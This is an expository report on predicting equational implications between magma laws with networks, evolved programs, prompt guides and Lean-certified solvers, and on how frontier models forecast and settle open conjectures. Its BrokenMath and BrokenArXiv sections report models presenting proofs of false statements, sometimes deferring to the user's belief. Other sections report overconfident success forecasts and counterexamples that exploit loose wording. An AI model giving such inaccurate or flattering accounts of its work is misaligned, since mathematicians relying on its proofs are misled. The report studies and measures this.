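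Random splits are also weak because they test mostly easy questions. During a real project, the pairs still open are harder than the ones already settled. In Monticone's thread, Tao suggested recovering an early version of the table, from before a large run of the prover Vampire settled almost all the true implications. Researchers could train a network on that version and test it on the last thousand or so implications that resisted the usual methods. Neither Monticone nor Bolan and colleagues report such a test. It would need careful scoring, because nearly all the last open implications were expected to be false, so a network that always answered "no" would score very well.

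### Laws that the network never trained on

The best evidence that a network learned something from the equations themselves comes from experiments Adam Topaz reported in Brox's thread. Topaz first trained a small transformer on a random 70% of the pairs, and it got about 97% of the rest right. Tsyrklevich then recommended splitting the data by law. Topaz picked 75% of the laws at random and trained only on pairs of those laws. Accuracy was again about 97%, both on pairs with at least one new law and on pairs with two new laws.

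The transformer reads each law in prefix notation, which puts the operation before its arguments, so x ◇ (y ◇ z) becomes ◇ x ◇ y z. It turns each law into a vector of 64 numbers. Topaz first trained the transformer on about two million randomly generated equations, then trained the system to predict from two vectors whether one law implies the other. During training, Topaz shuffled the variable names and swapped the two sides of an equation half the time, because neither changes a law's meaning. The weights take up about 1 MB, and a laptop was enough to train them.

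Transitivity can't directly explain this result. No training pair contains a new law, so the network has to predict from the law's text, without known implications to chain together or a memorized answer to whether the law is trivial.

The score also implies that the network does more than apply the simple rule about missing variables, and that it can recognize most of the 680 less obvious trivial laws as trivial. Pairs that start with one of these laws make up 14.5% of the table. If the new laws are a typical sample, a network that errs on 3% of all pairs must get at least 79% of these pairs right, even if all its errors are among them.

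But the network's 97% accuracy is slightly below the 97.7% achievable with a rule based only on which laws are trivial and which make all products equal. The network might be sorting each law separately into one of a few types and hardly comparing the two laws. Topaz could have tested this by reporting accuracy on pairs of nontrivial laws alone. Only 11.3% of those implications are true, so always answering "no" would be 88.7% accurate on them.

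The new laws were also closely related to laws in the training set. A law's mirror image, with every product reversed, is trivial exactly when the law itself is. Except for 84 laws that are their own mirror images, each new law had about a 75% chance of having its mirror image among the training laws. For a pair of new laws, the mirrored pair had about a 56% chance of being in the training data. A network that learned to match mirror images could take many answers from its training data. Other new laws differ from a training law by a single variable. Holding out whole families of mirror images and near copies would be a stricter test.

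Topaz saw no reasonable way to compare the transformer with Brox's network because their training data differed so much. Brox intended to try the convolutional network on Topaz's split, but the final report gives results only for random splits. Topaz also planned to train on 25% of the laws, which would have left far fewer related laws to copy from, but the thread contains no result for that experiment.

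### Placing laws by how often they hold

Berlioz and Melliès describe each law by how it behaves in random magmas rather than by its text. They fill in about 1,000 multiplication tables at random, with between 4 and 16 elements, and calculate the share of variable assignments that satisfy each law in each table. In a random magma with eight elements, for example, x ◇ y = y ◇ x holds about 23% of the time, because x and y are the same element in 1/8 of cases, and in the other 7/8 the two products agree with probability 1/8. Each law gets a list of about 1,000 numbers, which principal component analysis reduces to three coordinates.

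On this map, laws with the same number of operations on each side lie close together. Equivalent laws are also close, at an average distance of 0.69. When one law implies the other but not the reverse, the average is 7.17, or 5.29 if no other law on the list falls strictly between the two in the order of implication. Berlioz and Melliès take the clustering as a sign that the behavior of laws in finite magmas reflects what can be proved about them.

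Much of this clustering comes from trivial laws, which form about 90% of all pairs of equivalent laws. If one side of a law is a variable that is missing from the other side, the law holds in exactly 1/N of cases in every magma with N elements. The 816 laws of this form therefore have identical lists and sit at a single point. Pairs of them account for 27% of the equivalent pairs, which explains why the published distances have a lower quartile of zero.

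The direction of implications on the map may be more useful for prediction. Most arrows point toward laws that hold more often in random magmas. The extreme cases fit this pattern, since x = y implies every law and every law implies x = x, which always holds. A predictor could use the pattern as a clue, much as random truth assignments gave clues about entailment in propositional logic. Some of the implications that had been hard to prove seemed to go in the opposite direction, though Berlioz and Melliès were not sure of this. If they are right, the clue would be least reliable for the questions people most want answered.

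Finite magmas also can't settle every implication, because in about 820 pairs the first law implies the second in all finite magmas but not in some infinite one. For example, every finite magma that obeys x = y ◇ (x ◇ (y ◇ x)) also obeys x = (y ◇ x) ◇ (y ◇ (y ◇ x)), but some infinite magma obeys only the first. Berlioz and Melliès did not train a predictor, but they suggest adding their coordinates to the project's convolutional network to see whether it improves.

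### Laws with five operations

A network that had learned how equations imply one another should also work on longer equations. Bolan and colleagues thought their network could help provers decide what to try first, but they did not test it on longer laws. It may well have trouble with them, because its final step has separate weights for each position in the text, and longer laws would reach positions that were empty in training. Tao (2026), in *An implication predictor*, likewise had not tested an evolved, human-readable program on laws with more than four operations.

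Data for one such test already exists. Tsyrklevich (2024), in *Some results from order 5*, tried to find out which of the 57,882 laws with five operations are trivial. Provers showed that 19,392 are, and finite magmas showed that 38,318 are not, leaving 172 for closer study. About a third are trivial, nearly the same share as among the shorter laws, so a predictor could again get most of its score from the first law alone.

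Trivial laws are harder to recognize at this size, though. The rule about a missing variable identifies 55% of the trivial laws with up to four operations, but only 44% of those with five (8,526 of 19,392). On the 57,710 laws that Tsyrklevich settled in this way, always answering "not trivial" would score 66.4% and the rule would score 81.2%. A network trained on the shorter laws would have to score clearly above 81.2% to show that it had learned more than this rule.

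The proofs also get longer as laws gain operations. For laws with up to four operations, Vampire needed at most about 0.01 seconds and fewer than 50 steps to prove that a law is trivial. One law with five operations took about a second and more than 100 steps. If a network's accuracy fell as the proofs got longer, that would suggest it had learned to approximate a short search, whereas a network with steady accuracy would more likely be relying on features of the text.

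*ALPS* (Xie, Ye and Zhang, 2026) tests language models on a much harder selection of laws with five or more operations. None of these laws holds in a finite magma with more than one element, so each is either trivial (it holds only in one-element magmas) or holds in some infinite magma. The model must prove that the law is trivial or construct an infinite magma that satisfies it, and it gets no credit for a verdict alone. The strongest model succeeded on 14% of the problems that required a proof and on none that required an infinite magma.

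## Human-readable rules for the same implications, 2026

Brox and Vaquerizo's network stores what it learned in 700 kB of numbers that nobody can interpret. A predictor made of readable rules shows which facts about the equations it uses, so its accuracy indicates how much of the network's skill people can write down as rules.

### A program evolved on the table of answers

In February 2026, Tao made such a predictor with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and selects among the versions by an automatic score. The result is ordinary Python code that reads two laws as text and outputs a probability that the first implies the second.

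The first version mostly tested the laws on small magmas and tried easy substitutions. A small magma settles one of Tao's examples, which is whether x = (x ◇ x) ◇ x implies x ◇ (x ◇ y) = z ◇ (z ◇ y). In the magma with elements 0 and 1 where a ◇ b = a, the first law holds because both sides equal x. The second law becomes x = z, which fails when x is 0 and z is 1. The implication is therefore false, and the program gave it a probability of 0.001.

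A two-element magma has four products, each 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible multiplication tables. There are 19,683 tables with three elements and about 4.3 billion with four. Checking every table soon becomes impractical as the number of elements grows, and failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the implication is true.

Another of Tao's examples uses substitution to show that an implication is true. It starts from the law x = ((y ◇ z) ◇ x) ◇ (w ◇ u). This law makes every element a product, so y ◇ z and w ◇ u can be any elements a and b, and the law becomes (a ◇ x) ◇ b = x. If a is p ◇ q, this becomes ((p ◇ q) ◇ x) ◇ b = x. The same rule gives (p ◇ q) ◇ x = q, so q ◇ b = x for all q, b and x. A product can't equal two different elements, so the magma has only one element and the law implies every other law. The program gave this implication a probability of 0.999.

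Tao's program was right on about 98% of random implications. That is hardly better than the 97.7% you could get by knowing only which laws are trivial and which make all products equal, although the program has to work from the text of the laws. Random implications are mostly easy. In four of the five true ones that Tao lists, one side of the first law is a single variable that does not appear on the other side.

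Tao then generated harder implications and evolved a second version, which also uses linear formulas and better matching of expressions. It got five of the eight hard examples that Tao lists right, while always answering "false" would have gotten six. In all three mistakes, the program rated a false implication as likely. It gave a probability of 0.63 to one of them, the implication refuted by a five-element magma at the start of this report.

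The worst mistake was assigning a probability of 0.852 to the claim that x = ((y ◇ z) ◇ (z ◇ x)) ◇ y implies x ◇ x = (y ◇ (y ◇ y)) ◇ y. The log loss is −ln(1 − 0.852) = 1.91, compared with 0.69 for a guess of 0.5. The claim fails in a magma whose eight elements are triples of bits, added without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. Its operation is x ◇ y = T(x + y) + y, where T turns (a, b, c) into (c, a + c, b).

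- In this magma x ◇ x = x, because x + x is zero. The second law therefore reduces to x = y and fails.
- Applying T three times gives T³(y) = T(y) + y, so x ◇ y = T(x) + T³(y). The right side of the first law expands to T³(y) + T⁵(z) + T⁵(z) + T⁷(x) + T³(y). Equal terms cancel, leaving T⁷(x), which is x because seven applications of T return every triple to where it started. The first law therefore holds.

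Simpler linear formulas can't refute this claim. The operation x ◇ y = ax + by + c modulo n satisfies the first law only when n is 1 or 2, and in both cases the second law also holds. If Tao's program tried only such formulas, that would explain its mistake.

### Guides of ten kilobytes

In March 2026, Tao and Damek Davis launched the Mathematics Distillation Challenge with the SAIR Foundation. Contestants wrote a guide of at most 10 kB to help inexpensive language models judge whether one law implies another. The organizers gave the models the guide with each pair of laws. According to What's new, the models were right about 50% of the time without a guide and 55% to 60% with early guides. The main public set had equal numbers of true and false implications, so guessing would also score 50%. The smallest known compressed file of the laws and the full table of answers is 40 kB, too large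 to include in a guide.

Tao (2026), in *Modular Arithmetic Challenge*, reported in June that the first stage had produced several effective guides. Saha (2026), in *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*, explains one that finished 85th among 1,061 participants. It lists nine magmas, each with a test that needs only the text of a law:

| Operation a ◇ b | When a law holds |
|---|---|
| a | Both sides start with the same variable |
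| b | Both sides end with the same variable |
| A constant | Both sides contain ◇, or both are the same single variable |
| a + b, modulo 2 | Each variable's counts on the two sides differ by a multiple of 2 |
| a + b, modulo 3 | Each variable's counts on the two sides differ by a multiple of 3 |
| a + b, for whole numbers | Each variable occurs equally often on both sides |
| a + 1, modulo 3 | The first variables match, and their depths differ by a multiple of 3 |
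| b + 1, modulo 3 | The last variables match, and their depths differ by a multiple of 3 |
| −a − b, modulo 3 | Each variable's count, with odd depths counted as −1, agrees modulo 3 |

The depth of a variable is the number of operations that enclose it. The model has to apply all nine tests to both laws and answer "false" if one of the tested magmas satisfies the first law but not the second, and "true" otherwise. A model that follows these steps correctly never rejects a true implication, but it accepts every false one that only other magmas can refute. For the implication with the five-element counterexample, the constant operation is the only tested one that satisfies the first law. It also satisfies the second, so the procedure wrongly answers "true".

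The final leaderboard gives this guide's accuracy with three models:

| Model | Normal | Hard | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.8% | 74.0% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0% | 56.5% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.0% | 51.0% | 65.8% |

The average is 57.7%. On the leaderboard for GPT-OSS alone, the guide came 13th with 67.2%.

Gemma probably beat GPT-OSS on the extra-hard problems by departing from the procedure, although Saha suggests that Gemma did best because a smaller model follows the steps more faithfully. The evidence is in the models' F1 scores, which combine the share of "true" answers that are correct with the share of true implications that the model finds. GPT-OSS had an F1 of 66.4% on these problems, exactly what a model with 49.7% accuracy gets by always answering "true". A model that followed the procedure would always answer "true" if none of the nine magmas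 could refute the false implications in the set. Gemma's F1 was 48.4%. If half the problems were true, it answered "true" on only about 16% of the whole set.

Other guides scored much higher on particular public problems. *Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) lists official scores for 13 public guides on two hard sets, one with 200 problems and one with 400. The best guide on the smaller set scored 99.0% there and 56.3% on the larger one. The best on the larger set, which its author had named "hard3_overfitted", scored 81.3% there and 51.0% on the smaller one. Fitting a guide to a public set is easy. For the smaller set, a guide could list the 100 pairs of laws whose implications are true, which takes under 4 kB at about 35 characters per pair, and the model could answer "false" to everything else.

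Only one guide scored above 65% on both sets, with 83.0% and 70.8%. Its name, "bank_lookup_v8", suggests that it also contains a list to search. Another guide, by a contestant named Heath, applies a decision tree to five features of the first law, such as how many variables it has and how deeply they are nested. It scored 80.0% on the smaller set and 59.0% on the larger one. This guide never uses the second law, so it can't be reasoning about whether the first law implies the second, and the 80.0% must come from regularities in the problems.

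### When more rules make the answers worse

Cázares tried more than 40 prompts, the longest of which had 4,878 bytes. The best had 2,252 bytes. It first has the model check whether the first law forces a magma to have a single element, and then gives multiplication tables with two or three elements to try as counterexamples. With GPT-OSS 120B, it improved accuracy on the set of 400 hard problems:

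| Problems | No guide | 2,252-byte prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 195 true implications | 82.6% | 95.9% |
| 205 false implications | 38.0% | 63.4% |
| All 400 | 59.75% | 79.25% |

The model classified 26 more true implications and 52 more false ones correctly. Without the prompt, it was strongly biased toward answering "true", which the counterexample tables partly corrected. An earlier 1,776-byte prompt, which put the tables before the single-element check, scored 71.8%. Cázares attributes most of the improvement to the reordering but acknowledges that no controlled experiment has isolated its effect.

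Adding more rules often lowered accuracy. The longest prompt scored 54% on 50 of the hard problems. Llama 3.3 70B answered "false" to everything when given a 4,306-byte list of rules, but scored 60% with a 289-byte hint. Cázares had developed one of the rules in that list on a set where 65% of the implications were false. With the list, GPT-OSS scored 78.3% on that set but only 60.0% on a sample from a balanced set, where the rule wrongly rejected 51% of the true implications.

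The best prompt's advantage disappeared in the competition's official benchmark. On the larger hard set, the model scored 55.5% with that prompt, 56.3% without a guide, and 65.3% with the 1,776-byte prompt. The cause is unclear. Cázares blames a different mix of problems, but both evaluations drew on the same hard set, and they also ran the model through different providers with different output limits.

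The single-element check may be part of the problem. As Cázares describes it, the model checks whether some variable occurs exactly once on one side of the first law. The law x = x ◇ y passes this check because y occurs exactly once on the right, but the two-element magma with a ◇ b = a satisfies the law. The correct test is whether one side is a single variable that is missing from the other side. If the prompt uses the wording Cázares gives, it will lead models to accept false implications.

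*Less Is More* also states that every false implication fails in some small finite magma, and that a finite search can therefore always settle the false cases. This is wrong. Kissas (2026), in *Rózsa*, counts 819 implications among the project's laws that fail only in infinite magmas. The statement also conflicts with the undecidability of implication, which Cázares mentions in the same passage. A program that lists all possible proofs eventually finds a proof of any true implication. If every false implication had a finite counterexample, the program could search for one at the same time and would always reach an answer, so implication would be decidable.

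### Certificates in place of guesses

In the second stage, a correct verdict scores only if it comes with a proof or counterexample that Lean accepts. According to the rules on Reservoir, contestants submit a Python program of up to 500 kB. In the main track, the program has an hour for each problem and can call a language model. The rules' sample certificate for a false implication uses the two-element table for a ◇ b = a, and Lean checks every case.

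Kissas entered a solver called Rózsa, which alternates between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample. To find a proof, it applies the first law to parts of expressions and derives new equations from places where two applications overlap. To find a counterexample, it tries small tables, then formulas, including formulas on triples of bits like the one that refutes the 0.852 example. It also repairs tables that almost satisfy the first law by changing one entry at a time.

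Rózsa solved 199 of the 200 official problems and tied for sixth place. A local run with no language model solved the same 199, with a median time of under three seconds. It gave counterexamples for 100 of them:

| Elements in the counterexample | Problems |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 45 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 5 |

Most of the counterexamples were therefore larger than the two- and three-element tables in Cázares's prompt. A guide can contain larger tables, but a language model then has to compute many more products in writing without a mistake.

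*A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (Ma, Zhang and Cázares, 2026) describes a similar solver. Both solvers produced accepted certificates for all 400 hard problems on which the best prompt had scored 79.25%. They also solved all 800 published evaluation problems from the first stage. The developers had used the public problems to improve the solvers, so these scores don't predict performance on new problems. But Lean checked every certificate, so none of the answers was a lucky guess.

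The comparison with the guides is uneven, since each solver has more than 170 kB of code and can search for minutes. Still, guessing would seldom save time on these problems, because Ma and colleagues' prover proved all the true implications in the four main public sets, with a median time of one millisecond. Language models added little, and GPT-OSS 120B solved none of the six sample problems that an earlier version of the solver had left unsolved, even with feedback from failed attempts.

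A good predictor would be more useful where the solvers fail. Kissas tested Rózsa on 821 false implications, the 819 that need an infinite counterexample and two that may need one. Rózsa solved 147, all with one infinite magma or its mirror image. Ma and colleagues' solver produced no certificates for a set of 100 problems involving laws with five operations, where any counterexample must be infinite. The organizers don't know all the answers to that set.

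On such problems, a reliable guess could help a mathematician decide whether to look for a proof or an infinite magma. Testing finite magmas can't supply that guess. Saha's list includes one infinite magma, the whole numbers under addition, but whenever it refutes an implication, addition modulo some number does too. A rule that answers "true" unless a magma on the list is a counterexample would get all 819 implications wrong.

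## How well frontier models judge open conjectures, 2025 to 2026

A predictor can learn from a table of known answers for magma laws, but no such answers exist for open conjectures. A mathematician considering work on one with a language model could use three estimates: how likely the conjecture is to be true, how likely the model is to settle it, and how likely any proof it writes is to be correct. These estimates can differ widely. For Goldbach's conjecture, a reasonable probability might be 0.99 that it is true and 0.001 that a given model will settle it this week.

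In the instructions for their Lean prover, Moalla and colleagues warn against confusing truth with solvability and call "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" a fallacy. Failing to settle a conjecture can even be evidence that it is true. Suppose a model proves 10% of true conjectures and refutes 50% of false ones, perhaps because it is good at finding counterexamples. If it fails to settle a conjecture that had even odds of being true, the probability that it is true rises from 0.5 to 0.64.

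### Forecasts of what a model can settle

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested the forecasts of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model. In August 2026 they had it list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes using differential equations. They asked for 50 lesser-known conjectures and 50 fairly well-known ones, all of which the model had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. The model stated its probability of finding a complete proof or counterexample for each one, then worked on all 100 until 1 September, with access to the web, mathematical software and parallel copies that reviewed its work.

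Eight of the 100 conjectures turned out to have been settled before the forecasts, two of them by the model while it was compiling the list. Khaitan and colleagues also excluded five with faulty wording. For one of these, the model had found a "counterexample" by setting a parameter to zero, which made the equation hold for every function. The model settled nine of the remaining 87. Lean checked the arguments, although some of the formal proofs assume geometric results that Lean's library doesn't contain yet.

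The stated probabilities averaged 0.617, so the model should have settled about 54 conjectures.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average forecast | Settled | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 0.617 | 9 | 10.3% |

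The forecasts were far too high in every row, but the share of conjectures settled rose with the forecast, except in the top band, which held a single conjecture. The AUROC, which depends only on how the forecasts rank the conjectures, was 0.714. The Brier score, which also penalizes probabilities that are too high or too low, was 0.351. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored better, at 0.25.

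Multiplying every forecast by 0.168 would lower the average to 10.3% without changing the ranking. The Brier score would then be 0.090, compared with 0.093 for a constant guess of 10.3%. The ranking therefore adds little, and nearly all the improvement comes from knowing that the model settles about one in ten of the conjectures it picks. Nobody could have made either correction in advance, because both use the results.

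Even the ranking is uncertain, because it depends on nine successes. Two of the nine were about the same magnetic problem and three about the same kind of surface, so the nine amount to about six independent results. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Eight of the nine successes were among the lesser-known conjectures. The only success among the better-known ones had a forecast of 0.50, the lowest allowed. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 0.75 and five of the other 70. If the outcomes were independent, four or more of the nine successes would fall in the top group by chance about 7% of the time. There is also no record of how the model divided its effort, so it may have spent more effort on the conjectures it rated as promising.

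The model's choice of conjectures affects the results too. If its estimates contain random errors, a list of conjectures with estimates above 0.5 will include many whose estimates are too high. The model might therefore be less overconfident about conjectures that somebody else picked. The list also had no conjectures with estimates below 0.5, so the study can't show whether the model gives low estimates to hopeless ones, which would be an easier and perhaps more useful task.

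A common mistake was to treat a plausible reduction as nearly a proof. For example, the model estimated its chance of settling a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid at 0.85. It reduced the conjecture to the signs of two explicit quantities, but couldn't determine the signs.

### How much depends on the conjectures

In two benchmarks, models must prove either a conjecture or its negation in Lean. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) uses 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that Bloom chose as the most interesting and difficult of the open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

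| Conjectures | Model | Budget for each | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 Erdős problems | GPT-6 Astra | $300 | 3% |
| 87 in geometric analysis | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | not fixed | 10% |
| 492 about integer sequences | Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 30% |
| 100 of these 492 | Claude Fable 5 | $200 | 44% |

A forecast of success means little unless it specifies the problems and the budget. On the integer sequences, spending ten times as much raised the success rate by about ten percentage points.

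The chance of success also varies widely within a single benchmark. In further runs with varying budgets, GPT-6 Astra disproved one Erdős conjecture in all six attempts and proved each of two others in one attempt out of three. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. A well-calibrated forecaster would give these three groups very different probabilities, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't ask the model for any.

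### Conjectures picked at random

Famous successes may overstate how well models do on ordinary conjectures, so Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew a random sample from OpenConjecture, their dataset of conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026. They picked 200 papers and one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those that were left, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those still left after that. The second and third models could read the earlier attempts.

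| Attempt | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 70 | 55 |

A new copy of the same model then reviewed each answer and accepted about 105 of them (84%). The reviewer may miss the same errors as the solver, and no experts checked the answers. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates of newly solved problems.

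Many of the counterexamples were too simple to be what the people who posed the conjectures had in mind. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single vertex. The reviewing models judged that a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two attempts depended on imprecise wording. According to one review, the counterexample exploits a missing hypothesis. About 60% of the accepted counterexamples from those attempts were standard examples that a specialist would try early on. By contrast, five of GPT-6 Astra Pro's six involved a modification that wasn't obvious.

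Nine of the proofs were for conjectures that a later paper had already settled, although three of these included an independent argument.

The dataset also contains a model's scores for how likely each conjecture was to be settled soon. The scores averaged 0.34 for conjectures that the solvers proved and 0.26 for those they left open, with heavy overlap between the two groups. This fits the weak ranking that Khaitan and colleagues found, even though the conjectures here were a random sample. The length of a failed attempt and the number of lemmas proved in it did not predict whether the next attempt would succeed.

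### What share of conjectures are true?

Judging a truth classifier requires a base rate, the share of conjectures that are true. If every answer in Jenne and colleagues' sample of 200 conjectures were right, 55 would be known to be true, 70 known to be false and 75 still unknown, so the share of true ones would be between 27.5% and 65%. These figures apply to the statements as written. If half the counterexamples only exploited loose wording, 55 of the 90 conjectures settled as intended would be true, or 61%.

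*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) gives a similar figure for published work. The survey used a language model to search 32,944 mathematics papers from March to August 2026 for statements about how their authors used AI. By their own descriptions, the papers in which AI had contributed to the mathematics settled 510 named open problems, 329 (64.5%) as true and 181 as false.

Neither sample represents conjectures in general, because both include only conjectures that a person or a model could settle. A counterexample as simple as the trivial group would probably not be published, and a problem well known enough to have a name has usually survived the obvious tests. Counterexamples may also be easier to find than proofs. In the random sample, counterexamples outnumbered proofs in the first two attempts but not in the third, which is consistent with the easy counterexamples running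 out first. The conjectures that are still open could therefore be true more often than those already settled.

### Asking for proofs of false statements

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tests whether models will write proofs of false statements. A model that does so has misjudged both the statement and its own argument. The test uses 501 false statements based on problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. For example, one problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon, and the altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40. A language model altered the problems, and a former medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad revised the results to make them plausible.

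GPT-5, the best of the 11 models, wrote supposed proofs of 28.5% of the false statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them for 70.1%. On problems that originally asked for a proof, GPT-5's rate was 20.8% when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't. Models were thus less reliable on harder problems, where a mathematician would most want their judgment.

The wording of the request also mattered. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, claimed to prove 55.5% of the false statements but correctly disproved the vast majority when asked for a disproof. Petrov and colleagues conclude that it went along with the user's belief. However, a request for a disproof is itself a hint that the statement is probably false. Asking the model to disprove true statements as well would show whether it can tell true statements from false ones.

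In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five small optimization problems. On one, the model derived a bound that refuted their conjecture. On two others, its proofs looked convincing, but a detailed check revealed deep flaws.

Later models make this mistake much less often. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a benchmark run by MathArena, a platform for testing language models on mathematics. Since August 2026, its false statements have been claims that new papers refute, such as disproved conjectures. One problem is to prove that in some noncommutative finite group with an odd number of elements, two random elements commute with probability exactly 1/17. A model gets three points for calling the statement false, two for saying that it has no proof of the statement as given, one for changing the statement without saying so,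 and none for claiming a proof.

| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Always "I can't prove it" | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

GPT-6 Astra, which isn't in the table, gave 168 answers to the August questions and never claimed a proof. It called the statement false in 77 answers and reported in the other 91 that it couldn't prove the statement. This is a great improvement over GPT-5, although the tests differ. A mathematician can save a lot of checking if a model doesn't present bad proofs as good ones.

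But this result is weaker evidence that the model can judge truth. GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict in more than half its answers. Every statement in the benchmark is false, so a program that always answered "false" would score 100%. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI's o3 called a true theorem about α-open sets false all 16 times, and a model that tends to answer this way would score well on this benchmark. Only a test with both true and false statements can show whether a model can tell them apart or just tends to answer "false".

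### Forecasting truth directly

Dekoninck and colleagues also made a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. They trained Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, on a larger model's answers to almost 6,000 questions from older papers. Its accuracy on the true-or-false version rose by 10.6 percentage points. Training can therefore improve such verdicts, but the test used the questions from April and May, before the benchmark switched to claims that new papers refute. The false statements in those questions were altered versions of true theorems, so a model could have learned to recognize typical alterations, as networks did with altered equations.

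A stricter test would record a model's probability that each of many open conjectures is true, then score those probabilities once the conjectures are settled. No such study seems to have appeared yet. If 64.5% of the settled conjectures turned out to be true, always answering "true" would be 64.5% accurate, and reliably distinguishing a model with 75% accuracy from that baseline would take about 150 settled conjectures. Papers settled 510 named problems with the help of AI in under six months of 2026, so researchers wouldn't have to wait long. They could also ask an older model about conjectures that mathematicians settled after its training data ended.

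Researchers can test even sooner whether a model's probabilities are coherent. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colors it takes to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, unless the usual axioms of set theory leave it undecided. Adamczewski and Bloom include each possible answer as a separate conjecture. A model asked about each one in a separate conversation should give probabilities that add up to at most 1. If it gave 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, at least one of them must be too high, whatever the true answer is.

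### Reading truth from a model's internal states

A language model's answer might not reflect everything it has computed. Some researchers therefore train a probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) instead of its text. The usual method, described in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), is to run labeled statements through the model, take the activations at the last word or symbol, and train the probe to predict the labels.

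*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses one of the simplest kinds of probe. The probe subtracts the average activations from those for a given statement, leaving a list of numbers h. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get w·h, then estimates the probability that the statement is true as 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)). Training finds a direction w for which w·h tends to be positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The statements are simple, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "13+71=84".

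Probes can sometimes recover a correct answer that the model doesn't give. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a probe predicted the first digit of the correct sum with high accuracy, even when the model's answer was wrong. The probe was accurate only in the model's deeper layers, which suggests that the model had computed the digit itself. If the probe had learned to add, it would also have worked in any earlier layer where the two original numbers were easy to read from the activations.

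The evidence that a single direction represents truth in general is weaker. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites work in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of facts, but failed on tasks of another kind. A probe trained on statements about cities and sums may therefore fail on conjectures, and none of these studies tested such a probe on open conjectures.

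Even a probe that worked on conjectures might be detecting what is generally believed rather than what is true. The two have the same labels in training, because people already agree on the answers to all the training statements. A probe that had learned to detect belief would score just as well in testing, but on open conjectures it would only reproduce expert opinion. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing the probe on conjectures that experts believed and somebody later refuted, using a model trained before the refutations.

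### What mathematicians expected

In 2026, AI helped settle three famous conjectures about which mathematicians already had opinions. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed, lie on a single line. Most mathematicians expected it to be true, and by 2020 computers had confirmed it for more than ten trillion zeros. Some doubted it, including J. E. Littlewood, who wrote in 1962 that he believed it was false. In August 2026, according to Jin and colleagues, a version of Claude raised the share of zeros proved to be on the line and not repeated from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with Claude, confirming the majority view. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Lean proof as correct in *Lean verification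 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The majority was wrong about the unit distance conjecture. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the largest possible number grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every ε above 0. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements that beat this bound for some fixed ε, contrary to what it called the "prevailing belief". *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by mathematicians who checked the proof, says only that "perhaps most experts" believed the conjecture. Erdős himself had offered $500 for a disproof, according to The Decoder, but the offer doesn't show that he expected one.

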